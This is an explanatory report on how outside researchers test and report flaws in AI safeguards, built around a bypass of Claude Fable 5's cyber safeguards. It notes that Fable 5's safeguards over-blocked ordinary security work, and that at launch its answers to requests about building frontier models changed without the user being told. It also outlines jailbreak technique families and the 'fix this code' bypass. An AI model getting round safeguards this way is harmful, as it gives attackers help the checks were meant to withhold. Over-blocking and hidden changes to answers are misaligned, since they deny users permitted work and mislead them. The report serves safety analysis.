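# How outside researchers find flaws in AI safeguards, and what makes developers fix them

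## What is an AI safeguard, and what counts as a flaw in one?

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model with strong hacking and biology skills and safeguards to stop the public from using them. Within days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of those safeguards, and on 12 June the government put export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone until 1 July.

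A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Developers use several together, which engineers call defence in depth, because each one sometimes fails and an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber defences, Anthropic names four kinds: limits on who has access, safety classifiers, training that teaches the model to refuse, and monitoring after the event. They apply to a request in roughly that order.

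### The layers around Fable 5

The first kind of safeguard is control over who can use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can use Fable 5, but Anthropic released Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders of important software its strongest models. Anthropic can also lift some safeguards and keep others. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), includes a plan to give selected biologists a version with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

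Tests of models without their safeguards suggest how much the safeguards matter. Anthropic asked its models to turn known crashes in Firefox into working exploits (code that uses a vulnerability to make a program do what the attacker wants), in a test setup that left out some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.8, the next model down, in 8.8%. A member of the public who brings such a task to Fable 5 should get the Opus level of help, but someone with a good enough jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) would get help closer to the Mythos level.

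The safety classifier, a smaller AI system separate from the main model, does most of the sorting. It reads requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. On Fable 5, the check has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text, which uses little computing power. A second language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, then kept adding attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

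This design addresses weaknesses in an earlier one. Anthropic trained its first "constitutional classifiers" on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and they screened questions and answers separately. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but that attackers could still split a harmful meaning between question and answer so that each looked harmless alone. A classifier that reads both together more than halved the number of successful attempts by human testers, but required 50% more computing. Adding a first screening step that uses little computing reduced the total increase to about 1%.

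When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the apps pass it to Opus 4.8 and show the user a notice. Anthropic's main API instead blocks the request by default and returns a category of reason, though programmers can switch on the fallback. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) describes how, at launch, restrictions on requests about building frontier language models could change Fable 5's answers without notifying the user. Anthropic replaced these restrictions with a visible fallback on 10 June, and one of its executives later conceded that the secrecy had been a mistake. The secrecy would also have hindered outside testing, because people can hardly report an error in a safeguard if they cannot tell that it has acted.

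The model's own training is a further safeguard behind the classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes training the model to recognise malicious requests and to decline to help with harmful illegal activities. Anthropic measured this layer alone by testing Mythos 5 without the safeguards it adds at deployment. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model gave a harmless response to 97.09% of harmful single requests. The other 3% or so got some help without a jailbreak. That failure rate is respectable for one layer but plainly too high for a model with these skills.

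Monitoring happens after the model has responded. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It also has Claude assess a large share of conversations for signs of harm immediately after responding. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the other classifier, so they don't account for anything that both systems miss. Self-assessment only flags conversations for investigation and doesn't block anything.

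### The safety margin and its price

A classifier has to draw a line through a continuum, and in cybersecurity the middle of the continuum is crowded. Anthropic sorts cyber uses into four bands:

| Band | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, moving through a network after a break-in | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking |
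| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The blocking in the low-risk band is deliberate. It makes up much of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. With this margin, the model answers only requests that look very clearly safe. The safeguard therefore also blocks some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, reasoning that users would rather have the model's other abilities early than wait for more precise classifiers. It went further in biology, blocking almost every query at launch.

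Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and tells us little about the rate of false positives. It is also an average over all users, and people who do security work are the most likely to have harmless requests blocked. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports complaints from two of them. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. These are only two anecdotes, but Anthropic says it does not intend to block secure coding at all.

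The margin has changed several times since. It grew after the Amazon report, when a retrained classifier began to flag more harmless coding and debugging. It shrank in biology in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that new rules and another round of training cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and that the remaining ones now go to the newer Opus 5. In September Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still triggered more readily than those of Opus 5. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that the company claimed about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for 5.1.

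Anthropic made all these measurements itself. The two percentages are based on the number of blocks, so they don't show whether a classifier blocks less because it has become more accurate or because it has become more lenient. For the biology update, Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no rate.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

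The margin also affects how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. In a minor jailbreak, the prompt gets past the classifier, but the request is within the safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak goes beyond the margin and unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so the user can work with the model as if it had no safeguards. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then, including Amazon's, to be minor.

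A jailbreak's breadth matters because a real attack takes many steps, and an attacker with narrow jailbreaks needs a new one for each obstacle. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that worked with Anthropic, found a strategy that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Adapting the strategy to the launch version of the safeguards took five days of work. The firm also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but those did not work on other tasks.

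Some findings are hard to categorize because a jailbreak can work on a broad range of single questions without reliably completing an attack. Within a few hours of getting access, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests AI models) had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long task from start to finish. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, which seems fair.

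A safeguard flaw is a repeatable way in which a safeguard fails to block what its developer says it should block. This definition gives the developer a large say in what counts. Anthropic, for example, puts some tricks out of scope, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message), because the company publishes those itself. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed a jailbreak, and Anthropic answered that it was not a real one (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). A report therefore has to show both that the model did something and that the developer meant to prevent it.

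A safeguard can also fail without a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure in which the classifiers were not running. A tester prompting the public product would not have found this gap. Anthropic's later review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

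### How a safeguard flaw differs from a software vulnerability

Much of the vocabulary here comes from software security, where a vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can exploit. The comparison is helpful, but flaws in AI safeguards differ from software vulnerabilities in ways that affect how outsiders report them and how developers fix them.

An engineer can usually point to the error in faulty code, even though some exploits fail at times, especially those that depend on timing. A jailbreak is judged by how often it succeeds. It may need many retries, so one failed attempt to reproduce it proves little. Developers also measure the strength of a safeguard in percentages. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns to try to get a model through a short hacking task. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5.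 It is debatable whether the 5% success rate on Fable 5 amounts to a flaw. Anthropic thinks it does not indicate a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had defensive uses.

The boundary is also a judgement about use. A memory error in a browser is an error whoever triggers it. Writing an exploit is a crime or an ordinary day's work depending on who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier mostly has only the conversation to go on. The line depends on the rest of the market as well. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, and wants to block the ones that only Fable 5 can find. As rival models improve, an answer that counted as a failure in June could become acceptable by December without any change to Fable 5. (Scales for the severity of jailbreaks have to deal with the same moving baseline.)

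AI safeguards differ most from ordinary software in how flaws are repaired. A software patch normally replaces the faulty code, and others can check that the fault is gone, though a patch can be incomplete or break something else. Anthropic responded to Amazon's report by training an improved classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result, but some attempts may still get through, the figure covers only one technique, and the change brought the extra false positives mentioned above. Anthropic also says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that it is probably impossible to build a model that resists every jailbreak.

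### The vocabulary of disclosure

An external researcher is anyone who tests a model without working for its developer. The term covers academics, hobbyists, customers, investors, rivals and government institutes such as UK AISI. External researchers can have close ties to the developer. Amazon, for example, was one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners when its researchers found their bypass.

Coordinated disclosure, which many people still call "responsible disclosure", means telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Security researchers have long held that such reports help defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic endorses that view for software. A fix for a jailbreak is a drop in its success rate, so the researcher and the developer have to agree on how large a drop is enough before anyone publishes the technique. That question rarely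 comes up with an ordinary software patch.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Anthropic runs one for Fable 5's cyber safeguards with Gray Swan, a company that hosts such contests. Contestants may use other AI models as tools, but the model under test must do all of the key intellectual work. Otherwise, contestants could get the dangerous part elsewhere and claim it as a jailbreak.

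Researchers often also ask for a safe harbour, which is a promise by the developer not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. They want one because honest testers send a model the same kinds of requests as attackers do, and the developer's monitoring is meant to catch those requests.

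## How do people outside a lab find these flaws?

Most tests of a safeguard start with someone asking a model for something it should refuse, then changing the request until the model complies or the tester gives up. Anyone with an account can try this, but testers differ in skill and in how much of the system the developer lets them see. Both differences affect what testers find and, when they find nothing, how strongly that suggests the safeguard works.

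### Who looks, and what they can see

Government institutes usually get the most access. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave them: prototypes of its classifiers before launch, versions of its models from fully protected to unprotected, documents on how the safeguards work and which requests they prohibit, and live classifier scores. In critical phases, the company and the institutes were in touch every day.

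OpenAI gives UK AISI similar help. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute could see the exact wording of the company's policy, the labels that the classifiers gave each message, and the reasoning of the safety monitor, a separate model that decides whether to block an answer. Testers call this partial view of a system's insides grey-box access.

An ordinary user whose request is blocked learns only that the attempt failed. A tester who can see the classifier's score also learns whether the last change brought the request closer to getting through, and can build on the changes that helped. Unprotected versions show how the model would have answered without safeguards, so the tester can judge whether a jailbreak gets an answer of the same quality.

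Institutes can't count on early access, however. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic said in July it would give designated government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. But UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testing after release can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

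Private testing firms work under contract and can get nearly as much access. Four of them tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June, through a connection that behaved like the product but also showed the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels. OpenAI prefers firms that have worked on several of its launches, because they already know its policies and can refine their attacks from one model to the next.

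Some outside researchers look for flaws through bounty programs run by developers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered participants early access to unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 was open to selected researchers, by invitation and application, according to *GPT 5.5* by the blogger thezvi. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a narrow task in which entrants had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of a set of biology questions from a fresh chat, and only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

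Customers and cloud partners mostly test the product that everyone else uses. The members of Project Glasswing are an exception, because they could run the same task on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to see which capabilities the safeguards remove. Some of these companies are also rivals, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop their own models. A rival without such a partnership can generally test only what it can buy. thezvi would like OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google to each run every safety test that any one of them runs, which would at least make their results comparable.

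Academics and freelancers generally have access to the public product. Academics can also study open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and inspect, but the results may not carry over to closed models. Davies (2025), who leads UK AISI's red team (the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise.

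When freelancers test through an ordinary account, OpenAI may also restrict or ban it if they repeatedly try to chain exploits together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company considers high-risk, so a persistent freelancer could unknowingly test a stronger safeguard than most users face.

### The steps of a test

A researcher testing whether Fable 5 will write an exploit first has to check that Anthropic means to block this. Developing exploits is in the high-risk band, so an answer would count as a failure. Anthropic counts analysing malware and fixing simple vulnerabilities as benign, so getting Fable 5 to do either would not show a flaw. Finding new vulnerabilities is harder to classify because the line depends on what other widely available models can find, and the researcher needs to know what they can find before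 calling an answer a failure.

Next, the researcher makes the request in plain words and records the refusal. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the jailbreak worked or the model would have answered anyway. The researcher also needs to note which model replied, because Anthropic's apps pass flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that when a freelancer announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public.

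Then the researcher varies the request. The techniques fall into a few broad families:

- disguising the text, for example with ciphers or substituted characters
- supplying false context, such as a claim that somebody has already approved the request
- breaking a harmful task into pieces that look harmless
- adapting over a long conversation in response to the model's answers
- searching automatically, with software that generates variations and keeps the ones that work best

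Testers often combine them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's red team asking a model how to make a lethal mixture. The model refused, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave a list of materials and a recipe. In Anthropic's account of its work with the institutes, government testers built a system that took a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal.

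When the model does answer, the researcher has to grade the answer, which may be vague or wrong. The jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task, for instance if the model has to work out a disguised request. OpenAI checks for this with CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, succeeded on 83.6% of tasks when asked normally and on 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

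A single success may be luck, so the researcher repeats the attempt to get a success rate. Even a low rate can matter to a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. OpenAI scores Astra in a way that reflects this: for a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. (In real use, monitoring may catch the attacker before the hundredth attempt.)

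Finally, the researcher gives the same task, without a jailbreak, to weaker models that anyone can use. The difference between their results and those of the jailbroken model is the capability gain. If a weaker model does just as well, the jailbreak has got past the safeguard without giving an attacker anything new. Anthropic made this argument about the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had confirmed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same level of capability.

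The comparison is fair only if the weaker models get the same tools and a similar number of attempts. The AI Security Institute has found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. A researcher who gives the weaker models too little computing will overstate the capability gain.

### What testers have found

Anthropic let outsiders attack its first constitutional classifiers in two large trials. The first, an invitation-based bounty, ran for about two months before the company published its work on the classifiers at the end of January 2025. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get a model to answer ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. In February 2025 the company put a version of the system online for about a week and invited anyone to try to get through eight levels. More than 300 people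 spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Tests of newer models have had mixed results:

| Model (2026) | Testers | Effort | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | UK AISI | Six hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Bounty hunters | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones | SC Media |
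| Claude Fable 5 (June) | UK AISI | A brief initial window | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | UK AISI | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often taking hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Four private firms | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI |

Fable 5 may have had much better safeguards than GPT-5.6, but the table is weak evidence for it. UK AISI had several rounds of testing and extensive grey-box access for GPT-5.6, but only a short window before launch for Fable 5.

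The two developers also set different standards for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's first screening for the private firms required prohibited output on multiple examples, with longer tasks to follow. UK AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 might well have passed that first screening, but Anthropic counted it only as progress towards a universal jailbreak. On GPT-5.6, though, some of the institute's jailbreaks got the model through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

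For Astra, the four firms found nothing that met the criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI's staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the firms mainly got feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. OpenAI does not say whether the jailbreaks it found would have met the criteria it set for the firms, but they show that the system had weaknesses despite the firms' result.

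Known techniques are a much easier test for a safeguard than new ones. One of Anthropic's partners tried harmful single requests on Fable 5, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This is a useful check that old holes remain closed, but a developer can train against published techniques. However, 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, reports in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5. That count has not been independently confirmed, and a jailbreak that "works" may yield nothing dangerous.

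UK AISI's results over a longer period are more informative because the same team attacked successive models. Computer Weekly reports that by December 2025 the institute had found a way past every system it had tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. Davies gives an example in which it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement applies to certain kinds of malicious request on the best-protected models. Even with this improvement, a skilled team could still expect to break the safeguards within a working day.

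GPT-5.6 appears to be the latest commercial language model for which UK AISI has published results from testing misuse safeguards. The institute's later posts, up to late October, cover other topics, such as attacks that Astra carried out in simulations without being asked. CAISI does not seem to have published a safeguard test of any 2026 model, although Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5 before launch.

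### How much "none found" shows

The bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. A simple calculation shows how many might remain for others to find.

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and one find does not affect the next, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). The upper limit on r at 95% confidence is the rate that makes this chance 5%, which happens when rT is about 3. At any higher rate, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one jailbreak. If they find none in 1,000 hours, the limit is therefore about 3 finds per 1,000 hours.

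If outsiders then spend 10,000 hours on the model after launch, they could still find about 30 universal jailbreaks, or none, since the bounty's result is also consistent with a rate of zero. Ten thousand hours is a modest amount of effort for a popular product. A thousand people spending ten hours each would reach it, and Anthropic put the number of Fable 5 customers in the hundreds of millions.

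More testing lowers the limit, but slowly. Anthropic says that it, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards. If that meant 3,000 comparable hours with no flaws found, the limit would be 1 flaw per 1,000 hours, and outside researchers could still find about 10 flaws in 10,000 hours.

The early classifier trials offer a rough check on the method. Testers in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, which gives an upper limit of 1 per 1,000 hours, or about 4 in the 3,700 hours of the public demo. Participants in the demo found one. The demo ran a modified version of the system, so the two trials are not strictly comparable, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the bounty that no universal jailbreak existed.

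Real testers don't find flaws at a constant rate, most obviously because their skill varies. UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and a thousand hours of work by beginners might achieve less than a week of work by such a team. The rate also depends on the subject. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, against 10 minutes for some other harmful content. A total number of hours doesn't show these differences, or how the time was spent. The Fable 5 bounty averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, which suggests that much of the effort went into quick or automated tries.

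How people divide the hours also matters. Some jailbreaks take days of continuous work and don't succeed until near the end. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its strategy to Fable 5's launch safeguards. Two hundred people who each give up after five hours also add up to 1,000 hours, but they may never get as far as one team that keeps going for a week.

The rate also changes over time. Testers learn and carry their methods from one model to the next, and once someone publishes a technique, others can build on it. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make later hours of testing much more productive than earlier ones. Developers, meanwhile, repair safeguards during testing, which makes new flaws harder to find but also means that the early hours tested a system that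 no longer exists.

Sometimes outside testers cannot properly test the final version. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several changes, but UK AISI could not verify that they worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, and UK AISI said it expected to find similar ones with further testing.

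The figure of 30 shows that a clean result from 1,000 hours can be followed by a fairly large number of finds, even under assumptions that oversimplify the problem. The figure is not a forecast or a firm ceiling.

### Why these tests can miss narrow jailbreaks

All of this concerns universal jailbreaks, which developers understandably care about most. Tests designed to find them are not good at finding narrow ones. OpenAI told the private firms working on GPT-5.6 to focus on universal jailbreaks and screened out attacks that didn't work on multiple examples, which would exclude a trick that unlocked a single task. Bounties that reserve the main prize for a universal jailbreak give participants little reason to spend days looking for a narrower one, or to write one up when they come across it.

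The Fable 5 bounty did turn up two task-specific jailbreaks in 1,000 hours. Calculated the same way as before, the upper limit on that rate is about 6.3 per 1,000 hours. Ten thousand hours of similar effort would yield about 20 at the observed rate and up to about 63 at the upper limit. These figures are probably too low for narrow jailbreaks as a whole, because participants were mainly looking for something else.

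Narrow jailbreaks are also harder to search for systematically. A tester can look for a universal jailbreak with a small set of clearly harmful requests, because such a jailbreak should work on most of them. A narrow jailbreak may work only for one kind of task in one setting, and the tester has to think of that task first. There are too many possible tasks to try them all, and the hardest to anticipate are near the boundary between attack and defence, where a harmful request can look like ordinary work.

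Anthropic aimed to ensure that any remaining jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be narrow or take substantial resources to find. After thousands of hours of testing, no one had reported a universal jailbreak. A narrow bypass from Amazon's researchers reached the US government within days of launch. By Anthropic's account, it consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers make requests like that every day, so a test built around obviously malicious tasks could easily omit them.

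## What did Amazon's researchers find in Fable 5?

Amazon's researchers found that Fable 5 would repair insecure code after refusing to review it for security problems. Most of what the public knows about their test comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic privately sent her the researchers' paper and asked for her opinion. She described the paper in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

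### The test

The researchers used open-source software with vulnerabilities listed in the public catalogue of known flaws, and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Because they knew the flaws in advance, they could check whether a model had found them. A model's training data may have described a public vulnerability, so finding it could reflect memory more than skill. New code avoids that problem, although planted flaws are often simpler than those that survive for years in real software.

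The researchers gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and asked each to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked the models to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

A repaired file can also be useful to an attacker. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the vulnerabilities before it could fix them, so someone with a copy of another organisation's code could find its weak points the same way. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a security patch, and gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

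According to Anthropic's account of the paper, the model in one case produced code demonstrating how a vulnerability could be exploited. Moussouris's post leaves out this detail, though the code may have been one of the test scripts she mentions. A good way to test a patch is to attack both the old version and the new one, and check that the attack works only on the old one. Security professionals call code that demonstrates an attack a proof of concept. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5's ability to create proofs of concept appeared to be what alarmed the White House. He added that they can give attackers a blueprint but also help security teams protect their systems.

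Anthropic writes that the model produced the demonstration, while Moussouris stresses the manual work involved. If an expert had to supply the difficult part, the bypass would be much less useful to an attacker without that expertise.

Anthropic mentions "a number of" vulnerabilities, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, which relays other press reports, reports flaws in at least four programs. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate how often the request for a repair succeeded.

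Few people are known to have read the paper. Amazon's researchers wrote it, Amazon shared a report of the finding with administration officials, and Anthropic had a copy. In mid-June, Moussouris said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she said the company was not paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026).

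Kahn notes that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". That may explain why her review didn't persuade officials, but it is no reason to doubt her description of the test. Anthropic's later account is consistent with hers on the main facts. It would still be useful to have a second reviewer chosen by someone other than Anthropic.

Kahn reported on 15 June that it was still unknown why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. Three days later, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon had notified Anthropic promptly, but gave no date.

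### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tried the paper's tasks on other models. It reported that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and named three: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Every model that Anthropic tested could match Fable 5 on the single exploit demonstration. Besides those three, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration can't have required much skill. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any cyber capability unique to Mythos.

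This is the best evidence for Anthropic's side of the dispute, but Anthropic produced it while its product was offline. The company says it reviewed the paper with the government and Amazon, but it doesn't say that either of them ran or checked the comparison. It also doesn't say what tools the models had or how many attempts they got, so "could identify" might mean a model found a flaw every time or once in fifty tries. Nor does Anthropic say whether the five models that appear only in the second list could find the vulnerabilities themselves or only demonstrate one.

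Still, the comparison is probably accurate for the tasks it covers. Three of the eight models come from other companies, and anyone with the paper could rerun the tests. Amazon and the government both had the finding, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

The comparison shows that Fable 5 did nothing exceptional with the code Amazon's researchers gave it, but it is weaker evidence about other tasks. Someone with more difficult code might have got more out of the same request.

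### Ordinary defence or a dangerous capability?

Moussouris argues that the researchers found a flaw, fixed it and tested the fix, as defenders do every day. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so getting an answer was "not a guardrail bypass". She argues that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because a model that refuses such requests is worse at repairing software.

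Anthropic's position changed during June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), company officials told the administration on 12 June that the alleged jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In a public statement that night, Anthropic called it a "narrow potential jailbreak". By 30 June, the company was describing it as a method of bypassing the safeguards, but one that gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

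By the end of the month, Anthropic and Moussouris agreed that the work was defensive but still disagreed about whether it was a bypass. Anthropic had also trained a classifier to block the technique, which Moussouris had thought pointless. The classifier produced extra false positives, the kind of drawback she had warned about.

Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic's argument about other models did not persuade administration officials, who maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that pose a national security threat. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, called the issue serious but said it should be easy to resolve. An Anthropic source said the government gave the company no further details of the threat when demanding the models' removal.

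If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, getting it from Fable 5 adds nothing to what an attacker can do. This is true even though any answer that gets past Fable 5's classifiers comes, in one sense, from Mythos, which has the same weights.

The officials' case is more plausible as an argument about the safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can solve the same easy task, because jailbreaking GPT-5.5 would not give anyone access to Mythos-level skills. If a simple change of wording gets past Fable 5's classifiers on an easy task, it might also get past them on a hard one. This worry is reasonable, but the officials quoted in these reports gave no example of it happening.

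Amazon's public statements don't settle what its researchers found. On launch day, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told customers that Fable 5 had "strong safeguards" designed to make it safe for broader use. AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5*, warns that classifiers block dual-use cybersecurity content and that the model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. Its description of these restrictions does not mention the researchers' test.

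Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote about the safeguards in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* the day before Fable 5 returned. She says their most important objective is to keep adversaries from gaining the ability to do "deep vulnerability research", but she doesn't define the phrase or say whether the researchers had achieved it. It presumably means research that finds flaws other people and tools miss, and a test with known and planted vulnerabilities could hardly show that.

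Herzog also says that Amazon's AI red team worked with Anthropic on the improvements, and that the latest safeguards further reduce the risk of misuse. These claims are weak evidence about how dangerous the original bypass was, because a company can want a better safeguard without thinking the old one had failed badly. Amazon also had commercial reasons to reassure customers, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Fable 5.

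### The open letter

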